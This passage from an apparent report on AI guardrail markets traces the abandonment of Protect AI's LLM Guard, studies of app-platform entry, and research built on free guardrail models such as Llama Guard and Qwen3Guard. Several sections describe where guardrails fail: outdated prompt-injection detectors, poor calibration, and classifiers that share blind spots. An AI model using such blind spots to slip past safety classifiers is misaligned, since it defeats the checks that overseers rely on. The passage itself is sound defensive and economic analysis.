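The correction hasn't clearly happened. Acquisitions continued through 2026, and CRN described demand in the first half of the year as surging. Schulhoff's technical point could still be right, because customers can keep buying a product that doesn't work well, particularly if an auditor asks for one.

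Vendors generally respond that a classifier is only one layer of defense. Prompt Security argues that companies have to govern identity and an agent's behavior in real time as well as guard against prompt injection, which concedes much of the criticism. AariaSec goes further and designs for cases where an attacker has already taken over an agent. Its product learns which tools each agent normally uses and where the agent sends data, then raises an alarm when the agent departs from that pattern. The company has also published a benchmark that includes the kinds of attack on which it scores worst, which is unusual in an industry where some contracts forbid customers from running such tests.

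If customers come to share Schulhoff's view, vendors of stand-alone classifiers should suffer more than vendors of permissions and monitoring. Competition from free models should have the same effect, so the shift in what vendors sell fits both explanations, and the evidence from firms doesn't distinguish between them.

### The end of LLM Guard

LLM Guard was a free Python toolkit that checked prompts and replies. By the end it had 15 checks for prompts and 20 for replies, according to Cankurt, in *LLM Guard*. They covered prompt injection, personal data, passwords and toxic language, as well as minor features such as blocking mentions of competitors. The first version appeared on August 7, 2023, four months before Llama Guard. Laiyer, a company that worked on it, became part of Protect AI early in 2024.

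Protect AI's *Changelog* lists 17 releases in the last five months of 2023, 7 in 2024 and 1 in 2025. The last, version 0.3.16, came out on May 19, 2025. The heading for version 0.3.17 has nothing under it.

Ben blames the decline on Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI, after which development slowed. The dates only partly support this. Palo Alto Networks announced the deal in late April 2025 and completed it on July 22, according to RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025). But LLM Guard's last release followed a nine-month gap, so Protect AI had apparently lost interest before it had a new owner. The purchase may have ended any chance of a revival, since Palo Alto Networks planned to move Protect AI's team and technology into its paid platform, Prisma AIRS. Palo Alto Networks already sold a service that checks prompts, and LLM Guard was a free substitute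 for it. Theory predicts that a company in this position will neglect the free version.

Users of *LLM Guard* had little warning that Protect AI would stop maintaining it. In May 2026, a year after the last release, the company still said on the package page that it was "constantly improving and updating the repository". Ben reports that the project's GitHub repository became read-only on July 9. According to Cankurt's summary of the notice there, Protect AI no longer develops or maintains the toolkit or its models on Hugging Face.

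People were still installing LLM Guard in June 2026, when pepy.tech's download statistics page, *llm-guard*, showed 269,747 downloads in the previous 30 days and about 2.98 million in total. That 30-day count is roughly three times the monthly average over the toolkit's life. An unknown share of downloads come from automated tests, so this doesn't prove that three times as many companies were using it. The downloads suggest that Protect AI didn't abandon LLM Guard for lack of users, though users of a free toolkit bring in no money unless some of them buy something else.

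LLM Guard was a free project from Protect AI, not a paid product that free models had driven out of the market. Protect AI sold for at least $650 million, and work on LLM Guard stopped. Customers may come to rely on a free guardrail whose owner has no lasting reason to maintain it, which is a separate danger from the investment squeeze. Meta's Prompt Guard, last updated a month before LLM Guard, carries a similar risk.

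### What stops when a free tool stops

The archived version of LLM Guard still installs and runs, and its MIT licence lets anyone use and change it. But an unmaintained guardrail becomes outdated faster than many other programs, because attackers change their methods and the software around it changes too.

The project's last release fixed a bug in the check that hides text matching a pattern, such as an account number. The check had hidden only the first match, so if a bank's customer typed two account numbers, the second would have gone to the language model in full. Protect AI corrected this after someone reported it, but the original project no longer gets such ordinary maintenance and won't issue a fix if a similar bug turns up now.

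The same goes for security flaws in the packages LLM Guard depends on, which Ben points out include large, fast-changing machine-learning libraries. A company may eventually have to choose between keeping an old version of a library, with its known flaws, and moving to a new one that breaks LLM Guard. Library versions had caused trouble even while the toolkit was active. In September 2023 its developers had to keep one library at a particular version because another required it.

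Detection also gets worse over time because the software isn't updated. The check for leaked passwords and access keys relies partly on recognizing their formats, so it may miss keys if a company introduces a new format. Likewise, the model that detects prompt injections may miss attacks invented after it was last trained.

That model had clear limits from the start. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* says that it handles only English and doesn't detect jailbreaks. On 20,000 prompts from datasets it hadn't trained on, it had a recall of 99.74%, a precision of 91.59% and an accuracy of 95.25%, which together imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts. It also did poorly in Mozilla.ai's later test on emails and tables. Protect AI didn't train a third version on such material, though that might be expected of a maintained project.

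Fixes to an active project don't help users who don't update. In the quarter before June 2026, about 39% of LLM Guard downloads were of versions older than 0.3.16, which was by then a year old. Some of the companies that downloaded them probably still had the bug that hid only the first account number. A hosted vendor can fix such a bug for all its customers at once, which is one of the better reasons to pay for a hosted service.

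### What a fork can replace

Because the licence is permissive, anyone can copy the code and continue it as a separate project, called a fork. At least two people or companies seem to have done so. One fork is *llm guardrails maintained* on PyPI, the site where Python programmers publish packages. Its page promises prompt security patches and regular bug fixes. The other, also on PyPI, comes from the security vendor Akto, which numbered its version 0.3.17, the release that Protect AI had left blank.

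A competent programmer can do much of the routine work on a fork, such as updating the libraries, fixing bugs and adding a pattern for a new kind of access key. Keeping up with attacks is harder, because Protect AI trained its injection model partly on what it learned from LLM Guard's users, security competitions and research papers, and a new maintainer has to rebuild that supply of examples.

Outsiders can retrain the model, though, since its weights are open. astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, apparently a modest effort, raised recall on a public test of 116 items from 36.7% to 81.7%. The published percentages imply that the retrained version caught 49 of the test's 60 injections, compared with 22 for the original, while adding one false alarm. The extra training used examples from the same collection as the test, so the improvement on unfamiliar attacks is probably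 smaller.

Other copies of the model look newer than they are. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) halves the file from 467 to 233 megabytes and runs faster, but HikmaAI says it did not retrain the model. A buyer who saw only the date might assume that the model had been trained to detect attacks from 2026.

A fork mainly lacks reliable funding. If 100 companies split the cost of half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, each would pay $1,000, far less than it would spend on replacing LLM Guard. But each company has reason to let the others pay. Ben recommends a private fork only to companies that must run all their security software from source they control and have the staff to maintain the fork. Without such staff, he calls a fork "the archived repo with extra steps". The warning is fair, although Grepture would rather sell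 those companies its gateway.

Users also have to find the fork, since the old installation command still installs Protect AI's final version. They then have to trust the fork's maintainer. A guardrail reads every message that passes through an application, so a careless or dishonest maintainer could do serious harm.

Well-funded projects have this problem too. LiteLLM is a free gateway that connects applications to many companies' models. On October 21, 2026, its release system published a compromised version, which Jensen and Wang describe in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. A company that installs every update immediately is more exposed to this kind of attack than one that runs a frozen tool.

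LiteLLM now plans to send fixes for its most severe security flaws to organizations privately before publishing them, because AI agents can quickly work out from a public patch how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The problem is worse for an abandoned guardrail such as LLM Guard. When a fork publishes a fix for a flaw in LLM Guard, it also shows attackers how to exploit the original, which people can still install but which will never receive the fix.

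## Natural experiments in other software markets

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of free guardrail models on investment, so the closest causal evidence comes from other kinds of software. In a natural experiment, an outside event affects some firms but not similar ones, as if a researcher had assigned them to two groups. Researchers compare how much each group changed, using the unaffected firms to estimate what would have happened to the others without the event.

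Suppose Google releases a photo app, and researchers count how many of 100 photo apps and how many of 100 entertainment apps get a major update in a month.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo apps | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Entertainment apps | 20 | 23 | +3 |

The estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 extra updates per 100 photo apps. Entertainment apps had more updates to begin with, which doesn't bias the estimate, but the two groups must have been on the same trend. If photo apps were already speeding up for another reason, the estimate would overstate Google's effect.

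### Google Photos

On May 28, 2015, Google released Google Photos for Android without advance notice. It sorted and edited pictures, as many apps already did, and came with unlimited free storage. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016) compared 1,266 photo apps with 5,700 entertainment apps over the three months before and after the release. They measured innovation by major updates, which they identified from words such as "new" and "feature" in the release notes.

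Photo apps became 9.6 percentage points more likely to get a major update in a given month. That increase is more than five times the sample's average monthly rate of 1.8%. However, Foerderer and colleagues say in a footnote that developers release a major update about every two months, which is hard to reconcile with 1.8%. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

The researchers tested two explanations. If developers were trying to keep up with Google, updates should have gone to the apps whose ratings fell, but the researchers found no such pattern. The other explanation was that Google Photos drew attention to all photo apps, which brought their developers more users and feedback. Photo apps did receive more reviews after the release, and accounting for these reduced the estimated effect by more than a third. This evidence isn't conclusive, because new features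 can also prompt reviews. The 2018 version of *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* adds that the attention effect was strongest for larger developers with a wider range of apps.

### The threat of entry

Developers may also react before a large company enters their market. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied Android developers who had reason to expect a competing app from Google because Apple had just released one for the iPhone. They found that Apple entered 31 markets for iPhone apps between 2007 and 2015. Google entered 84% of the same markets, and Apple was first in 80% of the markets both entered, which implies that Google followed about four times in five when Apple went first.

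The study covers three markets: flashlights, podcasts, and a feature called Guided Access. Innovation on the threatened apps fell by 5.1% and their prices rose by 1.8%, compared with other developers' apps in the same category. Their developers shifted effort to other apps, making 4% more updates to their unaffected apps and releasing 3% to 10% more new apps. Developers whose threatened apps were popular instead increased innovation on them by 7.8%. Wen and Zhu had expected this, because a popular app can compete if Google stays out and is an attractive acquisition if Google enters.

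Less innovation in the threatened markets isn't necessarily a loss. Wen and Zhu point out that many apps already offered similar features, so the threat may have reduced wasteful duplication, which is plausible for flashlight apps.

### Apple's own apps and features

Developers call it "Sherlocking" when Apple releases something that competes with their apps. The term comes from Sherlock, an Apple search tool that copied the functions of an independent one called Watson. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026), the broadest study of the practice, covers 22 such releases between 2016 and 2021. It compares iPhone apps with similar apps in Google's store, using their descriptions to identify which apps compete.

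After Apple entered a market, about 22% fewer new apps from other developers appeared there, with a margin of error from roughly 10% to 33%. Existing apps didn't leave any faster, but more of them began to charge, even though Apple's product was free. Leyden attributes this to Apple taking over the part of the market that free, ad-supported apps used to serve, so developers turn to customers who will pay.

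When Apple built a feature into the iPhone's operating system, the share of free apps fell by 7.6 percentage points. That share hardly changed when Apple released a separate app that people could choose to install. Price increases were about 12 times as large for built-in features as for separate apps.

The result on new apps is fairly fragile. A January 2026 draft by Leyden estimated a fall of 2.6%, which was not statistically significant. That draft included only apps that had ranked in the top 200 of their category on at least 10% of days, which excludes many new apps. The July version includes any app that ranked there for even one day. The July sample is better for studying new apps, and the January estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 22%. But because the result appeared only after the sample changed, it needs independent confirmation.

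### Releases that rivals can build on

In January 2005, IBM promised not to enforce 500 software patents against anyone working on open-source software. This was closer to releasing open weights than Google Photos was, because it gave other developers something to use in their own products. In *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016) followed 2,054 American start-ups in 33 software markets from 1999 to 2009 to test whether start-ups released more open-source products in the markets where IBM had given up more patent claims.

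A 10% increase in the pledged claims was associated with a 1% to 3% increase in the number of start-ups entering a market with an open-source product. The start-ups made 242 such entries over the 11 years, or 22 a year, so an increase of that size would mean less than one more entry a year across all 33 markets. The effect was larger, at 4% to 5.5%, in markets where each invention builds heavily on earlier ones.

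The pledge didn't lead to more proprietary products. This supports a causal reading, since IBM had promised nothing to companies that sold proprietary software. If IBM had chosen markets that were about to grow, proprietary products should have increased too. Wen and colleagues can't separate the pledge's effect from that of IBM's other support for open-source software in those years, such as its legal fight with the SCO Group over Linux, so they treat the patents as a measure of the whole strategy.

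Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023), in *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, compared countries and found that when people in a country contribute more to projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, more technology companies start there the following year. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the same increase in contributions also raised the value of financing deals by 0.97% and the number of acquisitions by 0.3%.

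No single event divides these countries into affected and unaffected groups, and a growing technology industry could itself increase GitHub activity. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, a method that uses only the differences in GitHub activity that come from an outside source. The method works if that source affects the number of new companies only through GitHub activity. The published abstract of *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* says the researchers "cannot reject a causal interpretation", which is a weaker claim than having established one.

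### Open-weight AI models

The evidence on open-weight AI models is newer and weaker. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) compares researchers' activity on GitHub before and after Meta released LLaMA, its first widely used open model, in February 2023. Relative to a comparison group, researchers who worked on language models became less active in the week of the release and then increasingly active. A version of the test that ends 17 days after the release, just before OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, finds a smaller effect. The author warns against strong causal claims, and activity on GitHub is only a rough measure of research. Still, the result is some evidence that free weights attract research as well as replace weaker models.

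Start-ups may find it harder to benefit from free AI tools than researchers do. *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?* (Impink and Wright, 2025) compared similar software start-ups that did and didn't use generative AI in openly developed products. Those that did raised about 15% less funding, particularly where many competitors also used it. But start-ups that aimed at broad markets and adopted a tool within six months of its release raised about 30% more. No outside event determined which companies used AI, so weaker companies may simply have been more likely to adopt it.

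Two studies of financial markets are less informative about guardrails. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) examines share prices after two Chinese open-weight releases, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. It considers whether open models move profits from one part of the AI industry to another instead of destroying them, but calls its evidence descriptive because other major events happened at the same times. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that US government bonds move differently around open and closed model releases. This shows an effect of the releases only if their dates are unrelated to anything else that moves bond prices. Even then, bond prices reflect expectations about the whole economy, and a guardrail vendor's research budget is far too small to measurably affect them.

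### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree partly because the large company brings more attention to some categories than to others. Google Photos reached 100 million monthly users within five months, and some of them presumably went looking for other photo apps. In Wen and Zhu's study, Google hadn't yet released anything, so developers faced the prospect of competition without the publicity. But attention doesn't explain every result. *App Store Marketplace Competition* (2023) finds that Apple's own apps help other developers, while Google's reduce the number of people who use rival apps, which is the opposite of what the Google Photos case would suggest.

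Attention also helps some rivals more than others. In Leyden's study, demand grew for apps that remained different from Apple's product, but the gains faded for that product's closest competitors and may have turned into losses.

Whether rivals can build on the release matters too. IBM's patents lowered start-ups' legal risks and didn't compete with their products, so it is unsurprising that more start-ups entered. Apple's releases sometimes help developers and compete with them at the same time. In 2017 Apple released ARKit, which lets developers place virtual objects in a phone's view of a room without writing their own computer-vision software. ARKit is probably the closest parallel to an open guardrail model among Apple's 22 releases, but it is also the only one for which Leyden identifies a problem with the comparison group, because Google released a similar kit, ARCore.

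Developers' responses also depend on whether they sell on other platforms. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) studies Apple's 2017 release of its Files app. According to Leyden's summary of the results, developers who also sold on Android moved effort there, while those who sold only through Apple worked harder on the apps that Files threatened. A study that counted only iPhone updates could therefore find either more or less innovation, depending on which group was larger.

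Some of the conflict may come from studying only one or a few markets at a time. In the January draft, Leyden estimated seven outcomes separately for each of 23 markets, and 68% of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of those markets were tiny (one had 13 apps), so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. But the July draft finds that, for most outcomes, the differences between markets are too large to be due to chance. Google Photos and flashlights could therefore both be unusual cases.

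### How well the findings transfer to guardrails

The attention effect probably applies best to the earliest free guardrails. When Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, some companies may have learned they needed a guardrail and bought one. By the time Mistral AI released Shieldstral in August 2026, hundreds of vendors were advertising AI security products, so few buyers probably learned anything new from one more free model. Vendors also get less of the public feedback that seems to have helped photo apps, since few businesses publish reviews of their security software.

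Customers can judge the quality of a photo app more easily than that of a guardrail. They notice immediately when an app crops a picture badly, and their ratings warn other buyers. They also notice a guardrail's false alarms and complain about them, but a successful attack may leave no obvious trace. A vendor losing money to free competition could therefore cut its detection research for some time before customers noticed. App developers have less opportunity to cut quality unnoticed, so the app studies may understate how much guardrail quality would suffer.

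Some guardrail updates only keep up with new attacks, so counting updates would overstate progress. Small cuts to a vendor's research can also add up. Suppose attackers' new methods lower a guardrail's recall by 2 percentage points a month, and the vendor's usual research restores those 2 points. If the vendor reduces that work by 5.1%, as the threatened Android developers did, and the benefit falls in proportion, recall drops by about 0.1 points a month, or 1.2 points a year, for as long as the cut lasts.

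For the same reason, duplication is less wasteful in guardrails than in flashlight apps, where twenty nearly identical products are not much better than one. An attack that gets past one independently trained guardrail may fail against another. That benefit disappears if vendors all build on the same free weights.

The IBM study is the best guide to reuse, though it probably understates the benefit to vendors. IBM's pledge covered only open-source software, whereas a vendor can put an Apache-licensed guardrail model inside a proprietary product and charge for it. The pledge also had its largest effect where new work builds heavily on earlier work, as it does with classifiers. Unlike IBM's patents, however, Llama Guard and its successors compete with vendors' products as well as being used in them. Impink and Wright's results suggest that investors, too, may see little advantage in a tool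 that every rival can use.

The finding that applies best to guardrails may be that developers shift their effort to products the large company doesn't threaten. Guardrail vendors have many other products they could build, and many have already moved into permission controls and monitoring for agents. This fits Wen and Zhu's results, though the growth of agents would have drawn vendors there anyway. With such a shift, the same companies could do less research on harmful-text classifiers but more on other areas of security.

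The price results apply less well to guardrails. Android developers raised their prices under the threat of entry, and Apple's rivals began to charge, whereas a free guardrail is expected to push vendors' prices down. The apps in Leyden's study differed a good deal from Apple's products, so each had some customers who would pay for what Apple didn't offer. Two classifiers that sort the same messages into similar categories are much closer substitutes, so a vendor has less room to raise its price.

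Apple's built-in features are more like the guardrails that cloud providers include with their models than like weights that a company has to download and run, such as Llama Guard's. If the difference in size carries over, bundled guardrails would change vendors' pricing far more than Llama Guard does. The parallel isn't exact, because iPhone users can't remove Apple's features, whereas a company can usually switch off its cloud provider's filter and buy another.

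A direct study could compare vendors of harmful-text detectors with vendors of prompt-injection detectors before and after December 2023, because the first Llama Guard competed only with the harmful-text detectors. The study would need figures for research spending, which private companies rarely publish. Many vendors sell both products, and few existed long enough before Llama Guard to establish a trend. Demand for protection against prompt injection also grew as companies began to use agents, so the comparison group would have been changing for reasons unrelated to Llama Guard. Some vendors may also have guessed that a free model was coming, as Android developers did when Apple entered their markets, and changed their plans before December 2023.

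## Research output and spending on robustness

A direct study of how free guardrails affect robustness research would need data on vendors' research budgets, but AI developers, universities, governments and charities also fund this research. A free guardrail model could affect each funder differently. A vendor that loses sales might cut its research, while a university group might start a project because it can now download a guardrail and examine how it works.

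Research can also change while total spending stays the same. Money might move from research on harmful text to research on attacks on agents, or from people who publish their results to people who keep them private. Free guardrails could therefore affect the amount of investment, its direction and access to the results differently, improving one while making another worse.

### What a full count would include

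A full count would add up what each group spends on salaries, computing and data for robustness research. Nobody publishes all of this.

| Who pays | What they usually publish | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | total research spending (if they are listed companies), some papers and models | robustness's share of the total |
| Guardrail vendors | funding rounds, some papers and tools | research budgets and staff numbers, especially after a sale |
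| Universities | papers, code and authors' employers | the cost of each project |
| Governments and charities | grants and programme budgets | a consistent line between robustness and other safety research |

Company totals are a poor substitute for figures on robustness spending. Meta reportedly hoped to cut about 600 jobs in its AI unit in October 2025, in a year when it had promised $72 billion of AI investment, according to Fortune's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (2025). The cuts suggest that Meta was pulling back while the budget suggests it was expanding, and neither figure has a breakdown for robustness. OpenAI gave a more specific figure when it disclosed that safety reasoning took up to 16% of its computing power in some launches, but this covers running a safeguard and excludes research into better ones.

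The main evidence of public and charitable funding is where the researchers work. UniGuard is a version of Qwen3Guard that Pham and colleagues retrained to handle agents' logs, and two of the seven researchers behind it work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The Allen Institute for AI, which released the guardrail model WildGuard and its training data, is a nonprofit set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Governments and charities evidently pay for some of this research, but the researchers' employers aren't evidence of how much, or of whether governments and charities would have paid more if companies had given away less.

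Even a perfect record of spending could misrepresent how much research is done, because free models make research cheaper. For *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts in 7.9 hours on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. At 30 seconds per prompt and $30 an hour, human labeling would take about 808 hours and cost $24,250. With Llama Guard, a well-funded team would spend less on the same research, and a team without $24,250 could do research that otherwise wouldn't exist while adding little to total spending.

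### Building on free guardrails

Cruz Filho and colleagues at the Brazilian company Quickium, some of whom also work at public universities, used Llama Guard for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the verdicts of a larger "teacher" model. They gathered prompts from 24 public datasets and set five of the datasets aside for testing. After trying several guardrails as the teacher, they chose Llama Guard 3, had it sort the remaining prompts into seven categories of harm, and trained students of different sizes on its labels.

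One student has half a billion parameters, compared with the teacher's eight billion. It caught 70.8% of the harmful test prompts and wrongly flagged 23 of the 600 harmless ones, while Llama Guard caught 73.6% and wrongly flagged 29. A student with 66 million parameters caught 77.1% but wrongly flagged 62. It checks a prompt in about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor, so a company without a GPU could run it on every message.

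A model trained on another model's labels can learn that model's mistakes. Llama Guard, the labeling model here, often failed to flag personal information in a synthetic dataset made up almost entirely of it, so the researchers added the right label to all 1,711 examples. They could do this because they knew what the dataset contained. They could not have spotted mistakes this way in an ordinary collection of chat messages.

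Other researchers build their guardrails from the free models' weights. UniGuard began as the smallest Qwen3Guard, and Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, also started from Qwen3Guard and compared their guardrail with other free ones. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, retrained guardrails from Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba on only 779 conversations. Checking a long conversation in full takes a lot of computation, so Kim kept only the user's messages and rewrote them as a short list. For Qwen3Guard, this cut the average conversation in the test from 3,231 tokens to 173.

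The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the model. Qwen3Guard caught 93.8% of multi-turn jailbreaks after training on the short lists, compared with 54.9% after training on full conversations. Llama Guard caught about 24% after training on the short lists, compared with 75.1% after training on full conversations. These figures measure recall, so the retrained Qwen3Guard might also flag more harmless conversations. Kim, a single researcher at the Korean university KAIST, could run this experiment on three companies' guardrails because all three had published their weights. A hosted service wouldn't normally let a customer retrain its classifier, let alone publish the result.

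AI developers also reuse each other's work. NVIDIA made its first guardrail model, Aegis, by retraining Llama Guard, according to *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026). Meta trained the first Llama Guard partly on examples that Anthropic had published, according to a list of guardrails' training data in *TRACE* (2026), a paper on testing the safety of reasoning models. Google used the same Anthropic data for ShieldGemma. Anthropic has therefore contributed to two of the best-known free classifiers, though it keeps its own private.

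WildGuardMix, the Allen Institute's collection of 92,000 labelled examples, may have had more influence on later guardrails than any company's model weights. Cruz Filho et al. and Pham et al. both drew on it. Stepanov and Smechov, who work at two small companies, used it for their Opir family of guardrails, and ServiceNow used it for its AprielGuard guardrail. Another team translated it to train PolyGuard, a multilingual guardrail model unrelated to the Poly-Guard test. Because WildGuardMix came from a nonprofit, the research that depends on it provides little evidence about what would happen if Meta or Google stopped releasing guardrails.

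### Free guardrails as comparisons and test subjects

Researchers who build a new guardrail usually compare it with free ones. Stepanov and Smechov compared Opir with eight other guardrails. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) compared its guardrail with three generations of Llama Guard, three versions of Aegis, and ShieldGemma on eight benchmarks. In *OpenGuardrails*, Wang and Li (2025) copied the Qwen Team's entire evaluation method so that their scores would be comparable.

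Comparing a new model with a free guardrail is useful, but it is the weakest sign that free guardrails cause research. If Llama Guard didn't exist, the same researchers would probably have built the same model and compared it with something else. The comparisons can also make the new model look better than it is. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tests Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models on harmful prompts, and their F1 scores on one dataset were 7.7 and 8.5 out of 100. Prompt Guard isn't meant to sort content by subject, so almost any content classifier would beat it there.

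Some researchers study the free models themselves, as Young and Ray did in the tests described earlier. Pham and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a guardrail's confidence matches its accuracy. A guardrail that is 95% confident on average but right only 60% of the time has a calibration error of 35 points. Every public guardrail they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. If a company sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers, the reviewers would never see the confident mistakes. Researchers outside the vendor are much more likely to find such a flaw if they can download the model and inspect its probabilities.

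Many projects use free guardrails in more than one way.

| Project | What it reuses | Free guardrails in its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz Filho and colleagues | Llama Guard 3's labels, 24 public datasets | two sizes of Llama Guard 3 |
| Pham and colleagues | Qwen3Guard's weights, four public datasets | Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, several agent and policy guardrails |
| Kim | weights of Llama Guard 3, Nemotron Safety Guard and Qwen3Guard | the same three |
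| Stepanov and Smechov | parts of WildGuardMix and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 data | eight guardrails |
| Wang and Li | Chinese translations of WildGuardMix and four other datasets | Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and others |

### Why counts overstate the effect

Counting the papers that cite Llama Guard or the models derived from it would overstate the effect. Kim trained each of the three guardrails in five ways and repeated each run with three random starting points, which makes 45 sets of weights. If Kim uploaded each set separately, that one paper would add 45 to a count of derived models.

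Citations can also overstate how much a paper depended on free guardrails. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite the Llama Guard series in *ExpGuard*, but they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write most of their specialised training prompts and Claude, Gemini and a large Qwen model to label them. Free guardrails provided some of the data and the baselines. ExpGuard would probably exist without them, though perhaps in a slightly worse form.

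The number that matters is how many more projects exist than would have existed otherwise. If $U$ papers use a free guardrail, $d$ is the share that researchers would have written anyway with some other model, and $c$ is the number of other projects that people dropped because the free guardrail seemed good enough, then

$$\text{net effect} = U(1 - d) - c$$

Suppose 100 papers use Llama Guard, 70 of them would have appeared without it, and its release prevented 10 other projects. The net effect is 20 extra papers. If 95 would have appeared without it, the net effect is a loss of 5 papers. A citation count would be 100 in both cases. The number of prevented projects is also very hard to observe, because people rarely announce that they have dropped a project.

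Free models and data let a single researcher at KAIST and a small Brazilian company do work that would have been much harder if they had needed to train a guardrail from scratch. It is still unclear whether free models have raised or lowered total investment in robustness, because vendors may have made cuts that outsiders cannot see and that exceed any gain from such projects.

### Similar classifiers trained on similar data

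More papers don't necessarily mean more progress. *Efficient Safety Guardrails* trained three versions of one guardrail, each on a different public dataset: NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, and ToxicChat (real chatbot messages). It then tested each version on all three datasets. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
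| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on the test that matched its training data, by 6 to 15 points. Much of a high score can therefore come from learning what one dataset's creators consider harmful, and a new guardrail that tops a familiar benchmark may be no better at anything else.

Three other guardrails in the same comparison also trained on WildGuardMix, and all four scored between 86.9 and 89.1 on the WildGuard test. Wang and Li give the original WildGuard, from 2024, a score of 88.9, so by this measure scores barely improved in two years. Developers built some of the newer models to run faster or to explain their verdicts. Matching the older model's accuracy at a fraction of the cost is real progress, but not progress in withstanding attackers.

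Wang and Li released Chinese translations of WildGuardMix and of PolyGuard's data. Part of PolyGuard's training data is itself a machine translation of WildGuardMix, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), so the new collection may contain some examples twice.

Similar training also makes it less useful to combine guardrails. Llama Guard 3 missed 26.4% of the harmful prompts in the distillation test, and its half-billion-parameter student missed 29.2%. If their mistakes were unrelated, only about 7.7% of harmful prompts would get past both. If the student missed everything its teacher missed, 26.4% would, and adding the student to Llama Guard would catch nothing more. The actual share is somewhere in between, and probably closer to 26.4% than it would be for two guardrails with separate origins.

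It would be unfair to blame free releases for all this repetition, because vendors that train private classifiers on private data may duplicate each other just as much, and nobody can tell. Published data at least lets newcomers skip work that others have done, even if many of them then use it in very similar ways.

### Content classification and agent security

Free guardrails cover harmful text best, so if they strongly crowded out research, work on harmful text should have declined first. But researchers were still building new harmful-text classifiers throughout 2026. Cruz Filho and colleagues deliberately left out prompt injection and jailbreaks, which they treat as a separate line of research with its own models. Free labels and data may even attract researchers to harmful text, because it is the area where a small team can start with little money.

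Some of this research addresses gaps in the free models. Choi and colleagues, from KAIST and the Korean bank KakaoBank, built ExpGuard for finance, medicine and law. One of their examples is a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. Hiding it could deceive investors, but a general guardrail may not flag the request. The team collected 2,646 such technical terms and generated harmful and harmless prompts around them. ExpGuard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts in these fields and 15.3% on replies. KakaoBank helped to pay for this work although a dozen guardrails were available for free, presumably because none of them covered banking well enough.

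Research on guardrails for agents is growing too. Pham and colleagues compared UniGuard with AgentDoG, which checks records of an agent's actions, and with two guardrails that look for breaches of a written policy. AgentDoG did best on agents' records but worse at applying policies. Opir is mainly a content classifier, but it has separate labels for instructions hidden in web pages, emails, calendars and code repositories.

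Free guardrails probably did not cause the shift in research toward protecting agents. Companies began to deploy agents, which need protection that chatbots don't, and research would have followed anyway. But the free models did make that research cheaper. UniGuard builds on a free content classifier, so earlier spending on detecting harmful text was still useful. Data was the bigger obstacle. The four public datasets used for UniGuard contained prompts and replies but no agent logs, so a language model had to generate the logs. A company that runs millions of real agents has much better data, but little reason to publish it.

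### Research after a sale, and the Virtue AI hires

A vendor may stop publishing research when a larger company buys it. Protect AI's LLM Guard had no more releases once Palo Alto Networks owned the company, though work on it had slowed long before the sale. The researchers may have kept working on a paid product, in which case outsiders would see less research even if the buyer was spending more on it.

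In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that sold guardrails, automated red-teaming and tools for governing AI systems. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported that other team members were joining too. Meta didn't disclose the terms. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. An internal memo said that safety was "foundational" as Meta shipped products to billions of people and built more capable agents.

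Meta's hiring of three prominent specialists in AI security can be seen as new investment in robustness. Meta had more computing power and more users than any start-up, and its researchers could test defences on systems that outsiders never see. It probably would not have hired the specialists if it thought the free guardrails it had already released were enough.

One can also see it as a transfer of staff from vendors to Meta, where they would do similar work, so the total number of people working on robustness would stay the same. Outsiders would probably lose access to some of the results, since Meta hadn't released a new guardrail model for more than a year. Virtue AI had also worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST, and Anthropic might not want people at Meta probing its models for weaknesses.

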